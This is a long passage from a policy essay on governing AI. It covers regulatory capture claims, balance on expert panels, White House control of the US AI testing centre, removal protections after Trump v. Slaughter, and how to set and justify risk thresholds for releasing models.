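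Both coalitions want binding rules, and neither trusts companies to write them. They would start to disagree once a regulator had to set its priorities. A law that covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations could meet most of the September letter's demands, but it would leave out nearly all the software used to decide on housing, welfare or asylum, the subject of the November letter. One body could do both jobs, but it would need equality lawyers as well as virologists, and its budget would have to be divided between the two jobs.

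The breadth of the September coalition suggests that worry about catastrophe has spread well beyond its original network. But the consumer and family groups may have signed mainly to protect state laws or get safer chatbots for children, which the letter also mentions.

The British signatories complained specifically of inattention. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November and had not appeared when they wrote. Two weeks later, Burnham took a day to publish the AI Security Institute's warning about frontier AI. A prime minister will naturally hear his own officials first, so the choice of specialists inside government affects which warnings get a quick answer.

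### Bootleggers and Baptists

Campaigners can also be useful to companies that don't share their beliefs. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) illustrates this with American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could side with the bootleggers while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

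The economist Bruce Yandle got the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" while reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He was surprised that some industries feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published 16 years after his first article on the idea, he pointed out that bootleggers would never have supported a Sunday ban on drinking alcohol rather than selling it. Because such groups care about the details of a rule, he suggested looking there for signs of their influence: stricter limits for newcomers, exemptions for existing businesses, and requirements to use a particular technology instead of achieving a result.

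His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because power stations now had less reason to buy the cleaner coal from the west.

#### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. In Yandle's terms, he was accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger posing as a Baptist, a company that seeks regulation for commercial gain while claiming a moral motive.

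Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a Californian law that the company had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Its revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the law would apply to it.

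Yandle's clues suggest that Anthropic did not back SB 53 to hold back competitors. The law is easier on newcomers than on established firms, and it requires companies to disclose what they do but does not prescribe a technology. Anthropic helped to exempt startups, which a company that wanted to use the law to crush them would not have done.

This test does not refute two parts of the accusation. Anthropic already published a safety protocol, so the law required little new work from it, while a large rival without one had more to do. And the exemption doesn't protect large developers that release their models' weights. If a future law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that had released the model's weights could not comply, however rich it was. In August 2026, when Sacks repeated the charge, Amodei replied that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight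 models and dealt with their specific risks, according to Kahn. The text of the bills Anthropic supports will give a clearer indication of whether it means this.

Anthropic's $20 million gift to a campaign group in February 2026 also fits Yandle's theory, which led the economist Jason Shogren to work out in 1990 how much bootleggers should pay Baptists. But a company that sincerely feared AI would make the same gift. Sacks's charge fails Carpenter and Moss's standard because he showed neither that SB 53 had harmed the public nor that Anthropic intended it to. The bill that leaked in October 2026 gives more reason to suspect Anthropic of the opposite aim, getting weak federal rules that override stronger state ones.

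Yandle's theory applies equally to campaigns against regulation. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applied it to deregulation and found that the pattern was universal, while the winning moral argument changed with the administration. In 2026 that argument might be freedom or the race with China, and firms that escape testing would gain. The fact that some firms profit from a rule or its repeal does not show that it is a bad idea. Sunday closing laws, for example, may have been good or bad for the public regardless of what bootleggers earned from them.

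### Who decides what balance is?

Membership rules are the usual safeguard against domination by one group. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. The act does not cover an agency's own employees, so it did not apply to Christiano's appointment.

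A court applied the rule in March 2026 to the committee that recommends vaccines to Americans. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and appointed others, including vaccine sceptics. Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new appointments because the committee was probably not fairly balanced. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience of vaccines, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). *RFK Jr.'s Child Vaccine Policy Changes And Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked* (Spalding, 2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that non-experts cannot represent the range of views "within the relevant scientific community".

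On that reading, balance means a fair spread of informed opinion, and a minister can't achieve it by adding people who reject the field. But both sides could claim to be defending balance, and the campaign group Children's Health Defense asked the court to suspend the order. When the government's appeal came up in October, its lawyer complained that the order was preventing the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One appeal judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

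Judge Murphy's test would be much harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about which scientific community is relevant, and whoever chooses it largely decides what counts as balance. If the community is people who have studied catastrophic risk, most of them will take that risk seriously, since that is why they studied it. A committee drawn from computer science as a whole will include more doubters but fewer people who have ever tested a model for dangerous abilities. Scholars of discrimination might not qualify under either definition.

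It would be better not to leave that choice to the minister who makes the appointments. A legislature could list the kinds of expertise a body needs and let universities, professional societies, rights groups and industry each nominate candidates for the minister to choose from. The nominators would sometimes nominate loyalists, and the list of expertise would need regular revision. But a minister who wanted a one-sided panel would have to break a published rule to get it, and a court could more easily check whether the rule was broken than judge whether the panel had a fair range of opinions.

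Other safeguards don't require anyone to define balance. Lay members can ask why a risk is missing from the agenda, though they will struggle to challenge a test result. Fixed, staggered terms stop a single network or minister from filling every seat at once. If three of nine members leave every two years, it takes two rounds of appointments to replace a majority. But fixed terms may also remove a specialist whom the body can't easily replace.

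Disclosing funders costs little and has already proved useful, since both the British and the American investigations drew on grants that funders had made public. Disclosure should cover think tanks and campaigners on every side, and name the original donor. The Washington Examiner found that millions of dollars had reached Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy people in the technology industry. A register that listed only the foundation would not show whose money it was. Governments could also pay for the fellowships instead of private donors, which would keep the specialists and remove the suspicion that donors influence them.

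Publishing dissents also helps, because it reveals disagreements that a list of members and their donors can't. The Bank of England names the members of its Monetary Policy Committee who voted against each interest-rate decision. If an AI body did the same, a member who thought it was neglecting discrimination, or exaggerating the danger from pathogens, could put the argument on record and oblige the majority to answer it. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but the body could usually publish disagreements over priorities. If it went years without a dissent on such a contested subject, outsiders would have good reason to look at how it chose its members.

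## Control by the government of the day

A government that dislikes an expert body's findings can control it without packing its membership. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced the head of the US centre, stopped its reports and planned to move its staff closer to the people in charge.

### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and set it up by executive action inside the standards agency NIST, without legislation from Congress. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, the emphasis also moved from safety to standards and innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,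 a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

The centre's work changed less than its name, and it has gone on testing unreleased models under presidents of both parties. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told it to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had renegotiated its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the plan and Lutnick's directives.

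Its leadership troubles began in April 2026, when the administration dismissed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the dismissal to the administration's hostility to the company. Earlier in the year the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A government could reasonably hesitate to let a former Anthropic employee oversee tests of the company's models, but it would normally resolve that concern before hiring him.

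His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Nobody gave a reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026), though Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

Meanwhile the centre had stopped publishing most of its findings. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises two explanations from the Journal's unnamed sources. One was that officials worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The other was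 a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave the centre's existing work to a new group.

The order, signed on 2 June, created a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency run it. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

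The pause was partial. In July the American centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna cited reports that the centre no longer published what it learned about propaganda in Chinese models, although the president's own plan had called for it to study the subject.

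The rules for testing were also secret. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

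### Two readings of the move to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials. The AP withheld their names to protect current staff, so readers can't judge their motives or how much they witnessed firsthand.

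Other sources agree that the White House was taking more control of the centre, though the accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. That account came from a White House official. A senior Commerce Department official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, about when Burns lost his job.

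The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter the centre's findings, or tone them down to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, though Third Way's figure is somewhat higher.

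No one has shown that the White House changed a finding. The pause also affected reports on Chinese models, which the administration had good reason to publicise, so it looks more like a security decision or a dispute over authority than an attempt to hide an embarrassing result. But even if the White House has good reasons for controlling publication now, it could later misuse that control, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The promised benefits are easier to check, and by November neither the money nor a permanent director had arrived.

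Members of both parties wanted CAISI to resume publishing its reports on frontier AI models. Republican senator Ted Budd argued in a June letter that the reports helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

A testing body can be close to the head of government and still have its warnings published. The UK institute is also near the centre of power and has no statutory basis, yet Andy Burnham released its letter warning about AI within a day. That was his choice, however, and another prime minister could have withheld it. Joint testing gives both institutes some protection with little effort, because neither government can secretly change a result when the other has a copy.

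### What each legal protection prevents

A legislature has six main ways to protect an expert body from the government of the day.

| Protection | What it prevents | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Founding by statute | Ministers abolishing, renaming or moving the body on their own | Dismiss its head or cut its money |
| Fixed terms | A new government treating every post as vacant | Dismiss people before their terms end |
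| Dismissal only for cause | Removal over an unwelcome finding | Choose a more obedient successor when the term ends |
| Secure budget | Cuts as a punishment | Appoint a head who declines to spend the money |
| Duty to publish | Quiet suppression of findings | Delay reports, thin them out or claim a security exemption |
| Direct reporting to the legislature | Ministers editing findings before legislators see them | Rely on a friendly majority to ignore them |

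A fixed term gives an official little protection by itself. Directors of the FBI have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. The protection is stronger if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. American statutes with such a rule usually allow dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a president has to name a fault and a court can review whether it is real.

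A secure budget also depends on who runs the agency. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut its funding in an annual spending bill. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had just named acting director, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter.

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally required to post its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it removed them from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to find American military weaknesses in the reports. The department had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, so even if a court ordered the reports back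 online, the office would have far fewer people to find anything worth reporting.

Central banks provide the best evidence on whether laws can protect expert bodies from government control. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central bank laws and inflation in up to 72 countries. Among industrial countries, those that gave their central banks more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no visible relationship with inflation, but inflation was higher where governments replaced the central bank's governor more often. These are correlations, and public opposition to inflation might explain both the protective laws and the low inflation. Still, they suggest that legal protection works mainly where governments respect the law, and that rapid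 turnover of leaders is a warning sign. The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court took away one of these protections from most American regulators. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Trump had dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of the faults the statute required for dismissal.

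The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, and that the president must therefore be able to remove them at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them in federal court as executive power. An AI regulator that writes and enforces rules would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could remove its members at will.

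Advocates of a "Federal Reserve for AI" could not give it the Federal Reserve's protection against dismissal either. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep that protection because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes this exception as narrow. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

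A body that only tests and advises has a better chance of keeping its members protected from dismissal by the president. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, although his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Testers who examine models with a company's consent don't enforce anything against it. But earlier cases based the exception for expert boards without much executive power on *Humphrey's Executor*, so it is uncertain whether that exception survives. If Congress let the testers demand a model from an unwilling company, their claim to protection would be much weaker.

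American law therefore tends to give the least protection against dismissal to the bodies with the most power. Besides encouraging companies to be candid, this is another reason to keep testing separate from enforcement, since a separate testing body might keep that protection even if the regulator could not.

Congress can still limit a president's control of a regulator in other ways. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation of appointees, a quorum for decisions, votes that need more than a bare majority, and procedural rules. The Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies reach decisions, so a duty to consult, give reasons and publish evidence should survive.

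A quorum can have opposite effects depending on what happens when the regulator can't act. If a five-member AI commission needs four members present, a president can stop its work by dismissing the two members from the other party. If companies may release models unless the commission objects, the president has in effect abolished the rules. If companies need its approval first, as they would under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, they can't release anything until the president fills at least one seat. The industry would then press the president to restore the commission, and the Senate could use its vote on the nominee to ask for someone independent. Congress could also require four votes to approve a model that the testers had judged dangerous.

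Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given agencies such broad powers if it had known they would lose their independence. He also pointed out that Congress may need enough votes to override a presidential veto to take those powers back. The same would apply to an AI regulator, so before creating one, Congress should decide how much power it is willing to give a future president.

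### How David Nutt lost his job

The British government dismissed the chair of its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs in 2009, and the council's basis in statute did little to protect him. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which created the council, requires ministers to consult it before they change a drug's legal class. The act does not require them to follow its advice, and it did not limit their reasons for dismissing a member.

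The conflict built up over about a year. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest class, but the government moved it up to class B. In January 2009 the chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, published an article estimating that horse riding caused a serious injury or other harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him in Parliament. Ministers then rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from class A. In October a think tank published a lecture in which Nutt criticised the cannabis decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, told him to resign.

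Johnson argued that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. The argument has some merit, because ministers are responsible for policy and have to explain it. But Nutt had been talking about how much harm drugs do, and ministers had asked for advice on that subject. Five members of the council resigned within two weeks, and those who stayed knew what could happen to a member who published an unwelcome comparison.

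In March 2010 the government published its Principles of Scientific Advice. Under these, ministers should respect advisers' academic freedom, not prejudge advice, and explain publicly why they reject it. The Ministerial Code then required ministers to have regard to the principles. But the principles are not law, and a minister could justify another dismissal by citing the one that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. They are meant for outside advisers, so they would be of little help to the UK AI Security Institute's civil servants. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers more freedom in choosing the drugs council's members by removing a requirement to include people from particular professions, such as medicine and pharmacy.

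The council advised against banning khat, a plant stimulant, in 2013 and against tighter legal control of nitrous oxide in 2023. Ministers overruled it both times without dismissing anyone. That is a healthy way to disagree, since the public could read the advice and see who had rejected it. But in 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council because ministers were turning down candidates who had criticised them. A government can avoid the embarrassment of dismissing critics by not appointing them, so a rule on dismissal needs a fair appointment process too.

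### The case against independence

In his *Slaughter* opinion, Roberts makes a democratic argument as well as a legal one. Officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Voters who think a regulator is blocking useful AI, or letting dangerous AI through, can punish a president for it, but they can't do much about a commissioner with five years left to serve.

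Independence from ministers may increase dependence on industry. The political scientist Marver Bernstein made this argument in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A minister can defend an agency when companies attack it or legislators threaten its budget. A commission without that defence has to find support elsewhere, and once the public has lost interest, often only the companies it regulates still follow its work.

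An elected politician helped to undo the closest thing to a proven case of capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board's long protection of the established airlines. The board was an independent commission of this kind. In 1977 President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn its chair, and Kahn let airlines compete much more freely on fares and routes. The next year Congress passed a law that phased out the board's control over both.

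Politicians can want what the industry wants, as they did with offshore drilling when the Minerals Management Service was part of the US Interior Department. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they wanted regulators to do more for growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. Ministers who count on AI for growth are unlikely to protect a regulator from AI companies, and giving those ministers more control over it could increase both political and industry influence.

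A body can be accountable without taking private instructions. Courts can review its decisions, auditors can check its spending, and legislators can question its head in public. Ministers can also have the power to overrule it, provided they must do so openly. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the Treasury must put the order before Parliament. No government used this power in the Act's first 25 years. By contrast, when a body is informally asked to report to the White House, the public cannot tell who made a decision.

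### Paul Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks most of the argument about independence should happen before a legislature gives power away. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he sets conditions for delegating decisions to officials whom ministers can't easily control. The table applies the main conditions to setting interest rates, which he thinks can meet them, and to deciding whether a company may release an AI model.

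| Condition | Interest rates | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can set a clear goal and check progress | Yes, through an inflation target | Partly, since a risk threshold can be clear but disasters are too rare to count |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable | Mostly | Probably on biological weapons, much less on jobs or bias |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes, especially before elections | Yes, because the gains come before the harm |
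| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Fairly well | Partly, since tests can reveal a danger but can't prove safety |
| Officials don't make big choices about values or who gains and loses | Mostly, although savers and borrowers are affected differently | Only if the legislature sets the risk threshold |
| The legislature can oversee the results | Yes | Only with technical staff of its own |

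Judged by these conditions, an independent regulator with a general duty to balance AI's benefits against its harms would be a mistake, because it would make political choices that voters could not reverse. The case is much stronger for a narrow body that decides whether a model exceeds a limit, set by the legislature, on help with biological weapons. Elected politicians should continue to decide how much unemployment or discrimination to accept, within the limits of equality and human rights law.

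The division would not be perfectly clean, because a legislature might forbid models that give a beginner "substantial" help with a pathogen and leave officials to decide what counts as substantial. Tucker wants independent bodies to publish the principles they will use for such judgements, so that legislators can object before a difficult case arises. His requirement for tools that work is harder to satisfy. Taken strictly, it would delay an independent AI regulator until the science of testing was mature, and dangerous models might arrive before then. A legislature could instead delegate the power for three years and renew it only if the tests had proved useful.

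Tucker, who was at the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, also wants the law to set out in advance what happens in an emergency, when officials may reach the limits of their powers. For AI, the law could let the expert body halt a model for 72 hours if its agents were breaking into other companies' systems. A minister would then have to extend or lift the order and explain the decision to the legislature. The experts could act without waiting for a cabinet meeting, but an elected politician would answer for any longer halt.

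## Weighing harms against benefits

A minister deciding whether to extend or lift an emergency halt must compare the harm a model might do with the benefits people would lose without it. Every release decision involves the same comparison, even if nobody writes it down. Writing it as a formula helps separate the parts experts can settle from those they can't.

### The release formula

Let *p* be the probability that a new model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit it would bring if it is safe. Keeping the model off the market brings neither. Releasing it is then worthwhile on average if

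(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*,

which is the same as

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the limit on *p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the harm would be 99 times as large, the limit is 1%.

Two officials may agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about releasing it. The one who thinks the harm would be nine times the benefit would allow the release, and the one who thinks it would be 99 times the benefit would refuse. Further tests of the model would not settle the argument, because the officials already agree on the chance of danger, which is what the tests measure.

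Specialists can help with *H* and *B* too, for instance by estimating how many people an attack would kill. But somebody still has to decide how many hours saved at work are worth one life, and whether a British regulator should count a death in Lagos as much as one in Leeds. A virologist has no more authority on these questions than anybody else.

*B* is also easy to overstate. The benefit of one release is only what the new model adds to the models people already have, and if the alternative is a three-month delay, the public loses only three months of that added benefit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but that figure is for AI as a whole.

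### Value judgements in the evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. If he is right, experts can't just estimate *p* and leave the values to politicians, as the formula suggests. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more certainty that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

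One reply is that scientists can report a probability and leave others to act on it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires enough evidence. This overstates the problem a little, since a rough estimate commits a scientist to much less than a verdict does. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

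Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives a more practical reason to doubt the neat division. Scientists make many judgements long before they have a final number to report. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Pathologists risk causing needless regulation if they count every doubtful slide as cancer, but they may leave people exposed if they count none. One of the later reviews, which industry sponsored, helped weaken Maine's water standards.

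AI testers face the same problem when they mark a model's answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about growing a pathogen, and 12 of the answers would clearly help a beginner while another 18 might. The rate of dangerous help is 6% if the testers leave out the 18 doubtful answers and 15% if they include them. If the limit is 10%, whether the model passes depends on how the testers count those 18 answers.

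Douglas points out that institutions often choose which mistake to avoid. Emergency rooms treat many people who aren't having a heart attack so that they miss very few who are, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. She would rather have scientists discuss such choices openly than pretend not to make them, but she doesn't conclude that evidence is just opinion. An AI testing body could disclose its own choice by publishing its marking rules and giving the result both ways, 6% and 15%. Ministers would then know when their decision depended on the doubtful cases.

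### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but a regulator can usually wait and learn more. This matters most when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the possible harm is nine times the benefit *B*. Releasing it now is worth 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 9*B*, or 0.5*B* on average, so the formula permits release. But if three more months of testing would establish for certain whether the model was dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting would be better, because it would be worth 0.95 × 0.9*B*, or about 0.86*B*.

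If the company could withdraw the model after only a ninth of the harm had happened, releasing it immediately would be worth 0.9*B*, slightly more than waiting. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

A risk limit that looks strict for one release can be lax across many releases. If a regulator approves 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 18%.

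Another limitation is that the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Under the formula, such a system would pass if it saved the prisons enough money. Most people would think this unfair, and equality law exists partly to prevent it. Legislators can address this by ruling out some harms whatever the benefits, and applying the formula only to what remains.

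The greatest practical difficulty is that *p* may be unknown. Rough points out that researchers still disagree about what risks AI poses and how likely they are. If three experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.1%, 2% and 20%, the average is about 7%. A regulator with a limit of 10% would approve the model if it used the average and reject it if it followed the most worried expert. There are arguments for both approaches, and choosing between them is another decision about how cautious to be.

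### Who should set the risk threshold?

So far AI companies have mostly set their own limits. Twelve had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are the levels of model ability at which a company adds safeguards or considers a pause. They don't show how much risk the company is prepared to impose on other people.

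*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several also judged their risks relative to their competitors', which could let all of them lower their standards together. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests, but outsiders can't hold it to a limit it hasn't stated.

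Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 specialists in late 2024. The specialists generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular number. They also worried that companies might, deliberately or not, underestimate a risk and so stay below the threshold.

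The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the final decision belongs to a government accountable to Parliament. This is compatible with the survey if "set" means that many groups contribute and one of them is responsible. It seems to conflict with the Tony Blair Institute, which lists thresholds among the technical details that a law should delegate, but the conflict arises partly because "threshold" can mean two things. A minister could set a risk threshold by limiting how much any model may add to the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. Specialists could then set a capability threshold by working out which abilities would take a model over that limit. Only the capability threshold is a technical detail, and it is also the one that will need frequent revision.

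Politicians change their minds about how to balance AI's harms against its benefits. In February 2024 a Lords committee thought the government's AI policy was too narrowly focused on safety and might miss the technology's opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). In November 2026 the Commons committee wanted ten gaps in safety filled. The technology had changed a great deal in between. Such shifts might frustrate a company planning a release, but if elected politicians couldn't revise the balance, nobody whom voters can remove could.

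Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whether governments have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers have to prove that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two views. Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The uncertainty about models that pass matters most if governments have to prove danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety instead, as companies in other high-risk industries do.

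Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. If the limit is 1% and the tests show only that *p* lies somewhere between 0.5% and 4%, the company may release the model if the regulator has to prove danger, but must wait if the company has to prove safety. The case for making the company prove safety is strong where the harm would be irreversible. It is weaker for ordinary harms, where the cost of proof could keep useful products and small developers out of the market.

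### NICE and the price of a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a British public body, already applies a published limit to life-and-death decisions. It decides which new medicines the health service in England should pay for, and measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so a drug that gives a patient four more years at half of full health provides two QALYs.

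NICE compares a medicine's extra benefit with its extra cost. If this drug costs £60,000 more than the current treatment, it costs £30,000 per QALY. The standard range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, following a government decision that took effect in April 2026 (NICE, 2026). It had been £20,000 to £30,000 for more than 20 years. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the old range worked. A medicine had to cost less than the lower figure for a straightforward recommendation. Between the two figures, the committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. Above the upper figure, it did not regard the medicine as cost-effective.

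NICE is open about giving some patients priority over others. It can pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, which companies would otherwise have little reason to develop. The same money could have bought more treatment for other patients. Reasonable people disagree about whether this is fair, but they can see the figure and argue about it.

NICE publishes the evidence and consults on its draft recommendations. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies involved in the appraisal can then appeal on the ground that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. They can also go to court. In 2008 the drug company Eisai won a case in the Court of Appeal because NICE had refused to give it a fully working copy of the economic model behind a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. An AI company challenging a refusal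 would probably ask for the regulator's tests, which would be harder to hand over if they could help someone build a weapon.

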